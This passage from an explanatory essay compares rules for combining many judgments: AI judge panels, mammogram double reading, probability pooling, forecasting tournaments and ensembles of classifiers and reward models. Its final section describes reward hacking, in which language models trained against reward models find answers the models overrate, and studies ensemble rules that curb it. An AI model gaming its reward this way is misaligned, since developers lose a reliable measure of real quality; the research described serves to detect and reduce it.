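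About 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid because it was incorrect or referred to code the student had not written. Most judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Most of these judges were insensitive detectors, so a majority vote was likely to miss most errors.

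The majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges objected raised that to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of valid feedback.

Jain and colleagues were mainly interested in a different quantity, the share of each model's feedback that was valid. They measured how far each method's estimate of this share was from the experts' figure, and reported the largest error among the six labelled models:

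| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

In 9.7% of cases, a judge's vote was missing because its output was unusable. Often the judge had garbled the feedback it was supposed to assess. The majority rule required eight votes of "valid", so each missing vote counted against the feedback. The repair matched the garbled text to the original and standardised the labels, which reduced the missing share to 3.5%. The veto rule counted only votes of "invalid", so missing votes barely affected it.

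The veto needed human labels too. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four because it gave the smallest error on the labelled data, so the 2.8-point figure comes from the same data they used to set the threshold. In a separate test with held-out models and unrepaired data, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

The regression used human labels to correct for each judge's leniency. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share a of valid feedback and rejects a share b of invalid feedback, the judge will accept this share overall:

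g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 93% of a model's feedback, and labelled data show that it accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If g is the share of feedback that is valid, then 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g) = 0.93, so g is about 86%, well below the 93% the judge accepted. Jain and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to all the judges and models at once. With five labelled sets, the largest error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 percentage points, compared with 15.8 with no labels.

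The regression estimates a model's overall quality better than the other methods, but it does not identify which pieces of feedback are invalid. An operator who has to stop a particular bad output still needs a voting rule or something like it.

A veto can estimate the overall share of valid outputs closely and still miss most of the invalid ones. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto at its reported rates would catch 23 of them, miss 52 and wrongly reject 42 valid pieces. It would estimate the valid share at 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%, mostly because the misses and the wrong rejections nearly cancel out.

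A lower threshold would catch more invalid feedback, but even a single-judge veto could catch at most about 74% of it, because all 14 judges missed the same 26%. A veto would also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, because only about 58% of it was correctly accepted by all 14 judges. If 14 judges each caught 20% of errors independently, they would all miss the same error only 4% of the time.

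These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment covers only one task. Stronger judges would probably catch more invalid feedback, which might make a higher threshold better.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast-cancer screening also combines separate judgments, since many programmes have two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, a programme can recall the woman for further tests on either reader's recommendation (a 1-of-2 rule), ask the readers to reach a consensus, or leave the decision to an arbitrator.

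Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, compared such rules on 106,093 mammograms from the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists and two radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) read each mammogram. The researchers followed the women for about two years to find cancers the readers had missed.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
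| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 |
| Two radiologists with consensus | 1,448 | 528 |
| Either radiologist | 1,473 | 530 |
| Radiologists' consensus, plus every case the radiographers flagged | about 2,160 | 592 |

Recalling every woman flagged by either radiologist found two more cancers than consensus did and recalled 25 more women. The gap is small partly because, even under consensus, the programme recalled a woman if one radiologist still wanted to after the discussion.

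The second radiologist found fewer additional cancers than an independent reader would have. A single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers, so two would together find 87% if their misses were independent, but recalling patients flagged by either found only 68.8%. The second reader could see the first one's opinion, although they tried not to look before deciding. Some of the missed cancers were probably not visible to anyone or developed after the screening.

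The radiographers' readings would have caught more cancers. They flagged 713 women whose mammograms the radiologists had decided to pass, and 64 of these women turned out to have cancer. Recalling all 713 would have meant about 11 recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with fewer than three per cancer under the radiologists' consensus rule.

The programme instead asked two radiologists to review these 713 cases. They recalled 122 of the women and found 36 cancers. They overruled the radiographers' warning in the other 591 cases, and 28 of those women had a cancer that emerged later. The review avoided most of the unnecessary recalls but dismissed nearly half of the correct warnings.

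The extra warnings are also worth having when the second reader does not see the first one's decision. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 digital mammograms, the second reader added 612 recalls to the first reader's 2,928. Of those 612 recalls, 82 led to a cancer diagnosis, bringing the total to 698 cancers, and 530 were false alarms.

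Arbitration can be much stricter than recalling every woman flagged by either reader. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the two readers wanted to recall 5.09% and 4.73% of women when the second could not see the first's decision. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96%. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have meant recalling at least 5.09%, so arbitration overruled a reader's decision to recall for at least 11 women in every 1,000.

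Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 cases from one screening unit that had gone to a consensus meeting because the readings conflicted. The meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 had cancer. A rule requiring both readers to agree would have missed those 40 cancers, about one in every 20 disagreements.

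### Whether vetoes cause too many false alarms

The main objection to a veto is that it produces so many false alarms that users stop acting on any of them. In 10,000 cases with 100 dangers, a single-veto rule for the ten insensitive detectors gives 89 correct warnings and about 950 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. The veto is still the best rule in the table of thresholds above, but that result assumes that people respond to every alarm. If they ignored more than about a third of the alarms, the veto would catch fewer dangers than a two-vote rule whose alarms they always heeded.

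The objection is stronger when dangerous cases are rarer. If one case in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, catching that one dangerous case would not justify stopping so many safe ones.

One response is to require stronger evidence before a member raises an alarm. To keep the whole panel's false-alarm rate at 1%, ten independent members would each need a rate of about 0.1%. Any single member can still veto, but each will miss more dangers.

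Another response is to let one member trigger a review instead of stopping the action. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI system assessed each mammogram. A suspicious rating from either radiologist, or a risk score of 10 from the AI system, sent the case to a consensus meeting, which alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

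The value of this arrangement depends on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer examines the roughly 1,040 cases in 10,000 that the single-veto rule flags, and confirms 90% of the real dangers and 5% of the false alarms. The system then catches 80 of the 100 dangers and stops 47 safe cases. Requiring two alarms without review would catch only 62 dangers and stop 42 safe cases.

The Dutch radiologists who reviewed the radiographers' warnings did worse than this imagined reviewer. They confirmed 36 of 64 cancers, or 56%, and recalled 13% of the women who did not have cancer. Those cases were probably harder than average, since the radiologists had already passed them once. But at those rates, the review would catch 50 of the 100 dangers and stop 125 safe cases, which is worse on both counts than requiring two alarms.

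## Pooling forecasts by mean, median and log odds

A vote records each member's choice but not its confidence. If the members report probabilities instead, the aggregation rule can combine those directly, which statisticians call *pooling*. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the many pooling rules proposed by then, and a few simple ones remain in common use.

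### The formulas

Let p₁ to pₙ be the members' probabilities of danger. The *linear pool* is their weighted arithmetic mean:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean, which many machine-learning ensembles also use to combine their classifiers' outputs.

The *median* is the middle forecast when all are in order, or the mean of the two middle ones if n is even. A *trimmed mean* leaves out the k lowest and the k highest forecasts and averages the rest. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest forecast, then

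trimmed mean = (p₍k+1₎ + … + p₍n−k₎) / (n − 2k)

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, with oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), it is

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

Averaging the log odds with equal weights gives the same forecast as taking the geometric mean of the odds. With more than two possible outcomes, the rule takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1.

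*Extremizing* is an adjustment that forecasters make after pooling. It pushes a pooled probability p towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer:

extremized probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This raises the odds to the power a, which is normally greater than 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 75% (odds of 3) becomes 90% (odds of 9), and 25% becomes 10%.

The table applies these rules to the panel from the first section, where nine models put the probability of serious harm at 0.1% and the tenth at 50%. The last column shows how many of the ten models must report 50% for the pooled value to exceed 2%, the threshold for stopping when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

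| Rule | Pooled probability | Members at 50% needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.1% | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 0.1% | 2 |
| Median | 0.1% | 5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.2% | 5 |
| Mean, extremized with a = 2 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with a = 2 | 0.0004% | 8 |

Each rule therefore behaves somewhat like a k-of-n vote. Only the plain mean lets the lone warning stop the action, and it would do so even if the tenth model reported 19% instead of 50%. Under the logarithmic pool, the tenth model would have to be almost certain of harm, at odds of about ten billion to one, to stop the action. The extremized logarithmic pool produces a forecast 250 times lower than the lowest one on the panel.

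### A veto for whoever rules the danger out

The logarithmic pool gives one member a veto, but usually to block a warning rather than to raise one. The pool multiplies the members' odds, so a member that puts the probability of danger at exactly zero makes the result zero. If nine models report 99% and the tenth reports 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0%, while the mean is 89%. For this reason, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the logarithmic pool only for members who give every possible outcome a probability above zero.

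A single report of 100% forces the pooled forecast to 100%. If one member reports 0% and another reports 100%, the formula is undefined. Forecasters are much more likely to call a rare danger impossible than certain.

Forecasts close to zero cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose one of the nine models changes its forecast from 0.1% to one in a trillion. The mean falls only from 5.09% to 5.08%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 0.2% to 0.025%, even though no model is likely to have enough evidence to justify such confidence.

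### Mixtures and products

The linear pool is a mixture of the members' probability distributions. It gives the same probabilities as picking a member at random, according to the weights, and using its forecast. The logarithmic pool is a product of the distributions, so an outcome keeps a high probability only if no member gives it a very low one.

Suppose one forecaster expects a flood to crest at 2 metres and another expects 6 metres, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of half a metre. The mixture of these distributions has peaks at 2 and 6 metres. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 4 metres, which both forecasters consider very unlikely. If the dike is 5 metres high, the chance of flooding is 49% under the mixture and 2.3% under the logarithmic pool.

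Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies forecasts together, can also hide a danger that the members agree on if they disagree about its form. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of an accident at 50%, but one assigns 49.9% to a fire and 0.1% to a leak, and the other assigns the reverse. If the operator asks only about "an accident", linear and logarithmic pooling both give 50%. If the operator asks about a fire, a leak and no accident as three separate outcomes, the linear pool still gives a total of 50% for an accident, but the logarithmic pool gives only 8%, because each forecaster nearly rules out the type of accident the other expects.

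The linear pool avoids this because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List consider this a practical advantage because nobody can change an event's pooled probability by adding other events to the list of questions.

### What justifies each rule

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also keeps any opinion that all members share. Dietrich and List accept this as an argument about fair procedure, suitable for a committee that needs a compromise. They do not think it shows that the pooled number is accurate.

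The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on grounds of accuracy. The mean is the correct probability if one member has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which member this is. On the ten-model panel, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the probability of danger is 50% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 0.1%. An operator weighing expected harm should then use the mean, 5.1%.

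The usual objection to the mean is that the mean of calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the events it rates at 75% happen 75% of the time. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters each receive an independent signal that is right 75% of the time. When both signals point to the event, both forecasts and their mean are 75%, but the event happens 90% of the time. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that this fault is general, and that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible combination because it does not pool the forecasters' information.

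The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that it fits Bayes' rule when everyone receives the same new evidence. Suppose the ten models learn something that multiplies the odds of danger by 10. The logarithmic pool rises from 0.2% to 2%, whether the models update before pooling or the operator updates the pooled value afterwards. The linear pool's result depends on the order, giving 10% if the models update first and 35% if the operator updates the pooled value. Dietrich and List note that someone could exploit such a gap by choosing when to disclose the evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, add that the logarithmic pool is in a certain sense the best choice under log loss, a scoring rule that heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

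Dietrich and List restrict their case for the logarithmic pool to members who share the same information but interpret it differently. If each member has private evidence, the pooled value may have to lie outside the range of the forecasts, and an average never does. *Average probabilities, not log odds* concedes this point and gives an example with a prior of 10% and two experts who each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the odds to 1:1, so the right answer is 50%.

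For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*. With a prior that all members share, it becomes

pooled odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × … × (oₙ / prior odds)

Each bracket is the likelihood ratio of one member's private evidence, so this rule is equivalent to the ideal rule for independent detectors. Its result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior for the ten-model panel is 0.1%, the nine low forecasts reflect no private evidence and the tenth reflects strong evidence of danger, so the pooled probability is 50%. If the prior is 1%, each of the nine low forecasts reflects evidence that cuts the odds of danger about tenfold, and the pooled probability is about one in a billion.

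The same ten forecasts can therefore justify 50%, 5.1%, 0.2% or practically zero, depending on where they came from. *Support for Geometric Pooling* reports that when members share a prior and all have positive weights, the linear pool cannot match Bayesian updating except in trivial cases.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Most of the evidence on extremizing comes from a tournament in which teams competed to predict political events. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran it from 2011 to 2015. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) analysed one team's data from the first year, when 1,973 volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

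They give two reasons why averages tend to lie too close to 50%. The first is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best available forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one percentage point too high but up to 99 points too low, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards the middle. The second reason applies to both the mean and the median. Forecasters who know they lack information sensibly hedge towards 50%, but different forecasters lack different information, so the group as a whole knows more than any one member's hedged forecast suggests.

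Baron and colleagues looked for the exponent a that gave the best Brier score on 80 questions with two possible answers. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasters and rule | Score before extremizing | Best a | Score after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
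| More expert, median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The mean needs more extremizing than the median because it has an extra distortion to undo, and less expert forecasters need more because they hedge more. However, Baron and colleagues fitted each exponent to the same questions they used to score it, which makes the results look better than they should. They also left out one question as misleading. The average forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing does the most damage in such cases.

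*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula that combines forecasts in log odds and has one adjustable parameter. The formula beat several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people.

The advantage is smaller on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. On 899 of its resolved yes-or-no questions, the mean had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the logarithmic pool 0.130. Extremizing the logarithmic pool with a = 1.5 improved its score to 0.126, but that exponent was again chosen in hindsight. On a slightly smaller set of questions, a = 2.5 gave no improvement. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule's score by at least 0.013, which is more than the gap between the mean and the logarithmic pool.

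*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later analysis of geopolitical tournaments by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, separates the ways pooling can help. Simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and extract more of the information spread among forecasters. A correct warning from a single forecaster is such information, and averaging treats it much like noise.

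### Crowds of language models

There is less evidence on pooling numerical estimates from language models. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate from photographs the weights of 100 people, the weights of 100 objects and the prices of 100 products. On average, the median of the models' answers was closer to the truth than 68% of individual answers, and it did better than the mean. Asking the same model repeatedly, with more randomness in its answers, brought no significant benefit.

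Taking the median of one answer from each of three models discards the highest and the lowest. This works well if large deviations are usually mistakes, as they may be when a model guesses a price from a photograph. The experiment included no rare danger that only one model could detect, so it provides little evidence about warnings.

Talebirad and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues that did use probabilities. Twelve language models forecast 31 yes-or-no questions, and their pooled forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked best.

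### Why ordinary questions are a poor test for catastrophes

A pooling rule that performs best on ordinary questions may fail on rare catastrophes, partly because tournament organisers avoid questions about very unlikely events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the IARPA tournament picked questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The rules' results in that tournament are therefore little help in deciding how to pool a forecast of 0.1% with one of 50%.

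Extremizing is especially risky outside that range because the standard formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. This makes sense if the forecasters started near 50%. For a rare danger, they start near zero, and a forecast of 25% may reflect strong evidence. In the earlier example of two experts who moved from 10% to 25%, the right answer was 50%, but extremizing with a = 2 gives 10%, as if the experts had seen no evidence.

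A better version pushes forecasts away from the base rate, the frequency of such events in general:

pooled log odds = b + d × (m − b)

Here b is the log odds of the base rate, m is the mean of the members' log odds, and d is the strength of the adjustment. Standard extremizing is the special case where the base rate is 50%. The formula gives the logarithmic pool when d = 1 and the multiplicative pool when d = n. If the base rate for the ten-model panel is 0.1%, d = 2 gives 0.4%, a thousand times the 0.0004% from squaring the odds.

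Replacing 50% with the actual base rate of 36% improved this formula's Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106 on the recency-weighted Metaculus forecasts. Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but the base rate for a catastrophe is surely much further from 50% than 36% is.

Scoring the rules directly on rare dangers is also difficult. For a danger with a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who correctly says 1%. The gains from extremizing in the table above were at least 160 times larger. Luck can easily hide such a small difference. If 38 independent dangers each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 68% chance that none happens, in which case the rule that gives the lowest probabilities gets the best score.

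Something similar affected the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study in which 169 people forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts in those fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. Pooling the forecasts by median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters, but individuals did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many unlikely events that did not happen.

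At least one of the unlikely events did happen. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts 8.6%. Extremizing the superforecasters' figure with a = 2 would have lowered it to about 1 in 1,800.

In the XPT data, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. Picking out the forecasters who are most reliable on ordinary questions may therefore not help an operator decide whom to trust about catastrophes.

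### Catastrophic risk: where mean and median part ways

The choice of rule can matter more for catastrophic risks than for almost any ordinary question. Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which can be converted to a yearly risk. If forecasts of exactly zero are left out, the mean is about 1 in 830 per year, the median 1 in 7,800 and the logarithmic pool 1 in 18,000, so the mean is 22 times as high as the logarithmic pool. The ratio for extinction by nuclear war is almost the same.

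Seven forecasters, six of them superforecasters, put the risk from AI at exactly zero. Their forecasts had to be removed because a single zero would have made the logarithmic pool zero. The highest forecast was equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100, and it accounts for about a sixth of the mean.

A pooled forecast also depends on who is in the pool. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' median was 3%. If an operator pooled everyone, the result would depend on how many of each group the organisers had recruited.

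In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that an inability to control advanced AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. This gap is smaller because high answers were common enough to raise the median too.

The mean is easiest to justify in situations like these. A high forecast raises it even if nearly everyone disagrees, and expected harm rises in proportion to probability. If there is a real chance that the pessimists understand something the others do not, the pooled forecast should reflect it.

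But the mean gives a careless outlier the same weight as a well-informed one. Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* gave two examples with the same numbers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a good buy. In the second, ten people estimate their chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work out how rarely the sequence would occur by chance and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

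The mean is badly wrong about the lottery but much closer to the truth about the virus. The median and the logarithmic pool do well on the lottery but poorly on the virus. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both right. One way to gather more information is the surprisingly popular rule, in which members also predict the others' answers.

The mean is also the easiest of these rules to abuse, because one member in ten can keep the mean above the 2% threshold by always reporting 50%. A trimmed mean removes this problem but ignores every warning that comes from only one member, including the correct ones. An operator can instead calculate both the mean and the median and check the individual forecasts when the two differ widely, as they do on the ten-model panel, where the mean is 51 times the median.

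## Averaging predictions, reward scores and weights in machine learning

Machine-learning engineers usually combine models by taking a plain mean, though they seldom call it a "linear pool". They average models' predictions, the reward scores that models give to answers during training, and even the models' weights. Averaging weights is the most drastic of the three because it happens before the combined model receives any input.

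### Measuring disagreement between classifiers

Suppose five classifiers estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour. On one scan, all five report 0.8. On another, four report 1 and the fifth reports 0. The mean is 0.8 for both scans.

The standard way to tell these scans apart uses *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a probability is. For a yes-or-no question, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

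Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(mean of the members' probabilities) − mean of the members' own entropies

The first term is H(0.8), or 0.72 bits, for both scans. On the first scan, each member's own entropy is also 0.72 bits, so the disagreement is 0. On the second, every member gives a probability of 0 or 1, so each member's entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 0.72 bits.

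Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, call the first term total uncertainty, the second data uncertainty, and the difference between them knowledge uncertainty. The members should all be unsure in the same way about a blurred scan, but give different answers about a scan unlike anything in their training data. The difference is also known as mutual information, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) traces its use as a measure of knowledge uncertainty to work by Gal in 2016. It equals the members' average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from their mean. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

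The measure ignores the direction of dissent. Four classifiers at 0 and one at 1 also give 0.72 bits, so it cannot distinguish a lone alarm from a lone all-clear. With more than two classes, it also does not show which classes the classifiers disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that in medical grading, confusing grade 0 with grade 1 may be harmless while confusing grade 0 with grade 3 is dangerous, but both can produce the same value.

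This measure of disagreement is also insensitive to disagreement about rare dangers. The ten-model panel from the first section, with nine forecasts of 0.1% and one of 50%, has a disagreement of 0.18 bits. If the tenth forecast were 5%, still fifty times the others, the disagreement would be only 0.013 bits, less than half the 0.029 bits of a panel with five forecasts of 40% and five of 60%. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested withholding automatic triage when disagreement is high. A hospital that does this could therefore miss a lone warning about a rare danger.

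Low disagreement also does not show that the members have learned the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that under one kind of training, the spread between members shrinks to zero while their epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Under another, the spread comes from the random initial weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chose.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

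To save computation, engineers often use *distillation*, in which they train a single new model, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's output. In the standard method, the student learns to match the ensemble's mean, so its target is 0.8 for both scans and it cannot learn that the scans differ.

If the student still gives only one probability, averaging its training loss over all five predictions has the same effect as training it on their mean, because the usual loss is linear in the target.

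A student network can match its ensemble's accuracy and still lose information about uncertainty. On an artificial task with three classes, Malinin and colleagues found an error rate of 13.2% for single networks and 12.6% for an ensemble of ten. A student trained on the ensemble's mean also had an error rate of 12.6%. But as Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020) note in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, standard distillation erases the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty.

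A student model can preserve the disagreement between ensemble members by having several outputs. In *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020), the student has one shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each member. Each head learns to imitate its member, so an engineer can still compare the heads' predictions. The student is only slightly larger than an ordinary one.

Malinin and colleagues instead train the student to describe how the members' predictions are spread out. It outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over possible predictions. With α₁ for "tumour" and α₂ for "no tumour", the mean prediction is

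probability of a tumour = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂)

The sum α₁ + α₂ determines the spread. With values of 800 and 200, all members output about 0.8, and the disagreement is below 0.001 bits. Values of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same mean, but about four in five members output almost 1 and the rest almost 0, and the disagreement is 0.65 bits.

Malinin and colleagues warn that a Dirichlet distribution may be too simple to capture an ensemble's behaviour, for example when one model disagrees with the rest. The Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance as the ten-model panel has a density that is highest at zero and falls steadily, with no second peak at 50%. A student model that learned this distribution would indicate disagreement, but not that one member differed from nine others that agreed.

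Such students are also hard to train. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) reports that they learn poorly on large tasks, and replaces the members' raw predictions with a smoother target that has the same statistics. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) finds that copying members one by one also tends to lose much of the ensemble's uncertainty when the copies are much smaller than the originals. It proposes a more flexible distribution.

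The members must also disagree on the data used for distillation. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) points out that many large image classifiers are overconfident and fit their training data almost perfectly. On that data they all give the same answer, so the student has no disagreement to learn from.

Researchers have only recently applied these methods to language models. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained Dirichlet students for text classification, but not for text generation. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains six small models in three pairs, each of which imitates one member of a family of larger models. The typical error in their uncertainty estimates was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for untrained small models. Their ranking of inputs by uncertainty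 improved less. Its correlation with the correct ranking rose from 0.88 to 0.92.

### Averaging reward scores

Developers often train language models using *reward models*, which score answers by how much human raters would probably like them. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model so its answers score higher.

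Both methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates. When the score goes up but the quality doesn't, researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. An ensemble of reward models may help, since its members may not all overrate the same answers. The minority signal is then a low score from one member on an answer that the others score highly.

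*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The table shows the results of these rules, and of the median, for two answers. Five reward models score answer A at 8, 8, 8, 8 and −4, and all five score answer B at 5.

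| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | 5 | A |
| Median | 8 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | −4 | 5 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −5.9 | 5 | B |

B is the better choice if the fifth model gave −4 because it detected an invented quotation, but A is probably better if that model is faulty. A's mean score is only slightly higher than B's, and subtracting just 0.03 times the variance from each mean would put B ahead.

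Taking the minimum score lets any member's low score override the others, but it only makes sense if the members' scores are comparable. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question, which determines the difference between two scores but not their level. A member whose scores were consistently lower than the others' would set the minimum every time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair of scores towards zero.

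The variance penalty, like the entropy measure, does not reflect the direction of the dissent. An answer with four scores of 3.2 and one of 15.2 has the same mean and variance as answer A, so its penalized score is also −5.9, even though its dissenting score is far above the others.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that all three of Coste and colleagues' rules are versions or approximations of one formula:

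combined score = −β × ln(mean of e^(−score/β))

When β is very large, this gives the mean, and as β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. For answer A, the result is 4.2 when β = 10 and −2.4 when β = 1. Subtracting 1/(2β) times the variance from the mean gives the same result if the scores follow a bell curve, and approximates it otherwise. For answer A with β = 1, the approximation is −5.9, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues argue that no weighting of the members could justify such a score. They illustrate the problem with ten reward models, of which eight score an answer highly and two flag it. Scores with a few strong dissents are far from a bell curve, so the approximation is least reliable when there is a minority warning.

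### What the experiments found

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation that used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its labels, and in some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. Then they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt.

The ensembles improved final answer quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced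 performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used preferences from real people and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the short final stage. On a summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to judge how often best-of-n selection produced a better summary than the original language model. Best-of-n selection did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble.

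The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, though cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on the summarisation task. The two studies may disagree about the minimum partly because random label errors in a simulation differ from the systematic preferences of real raters.

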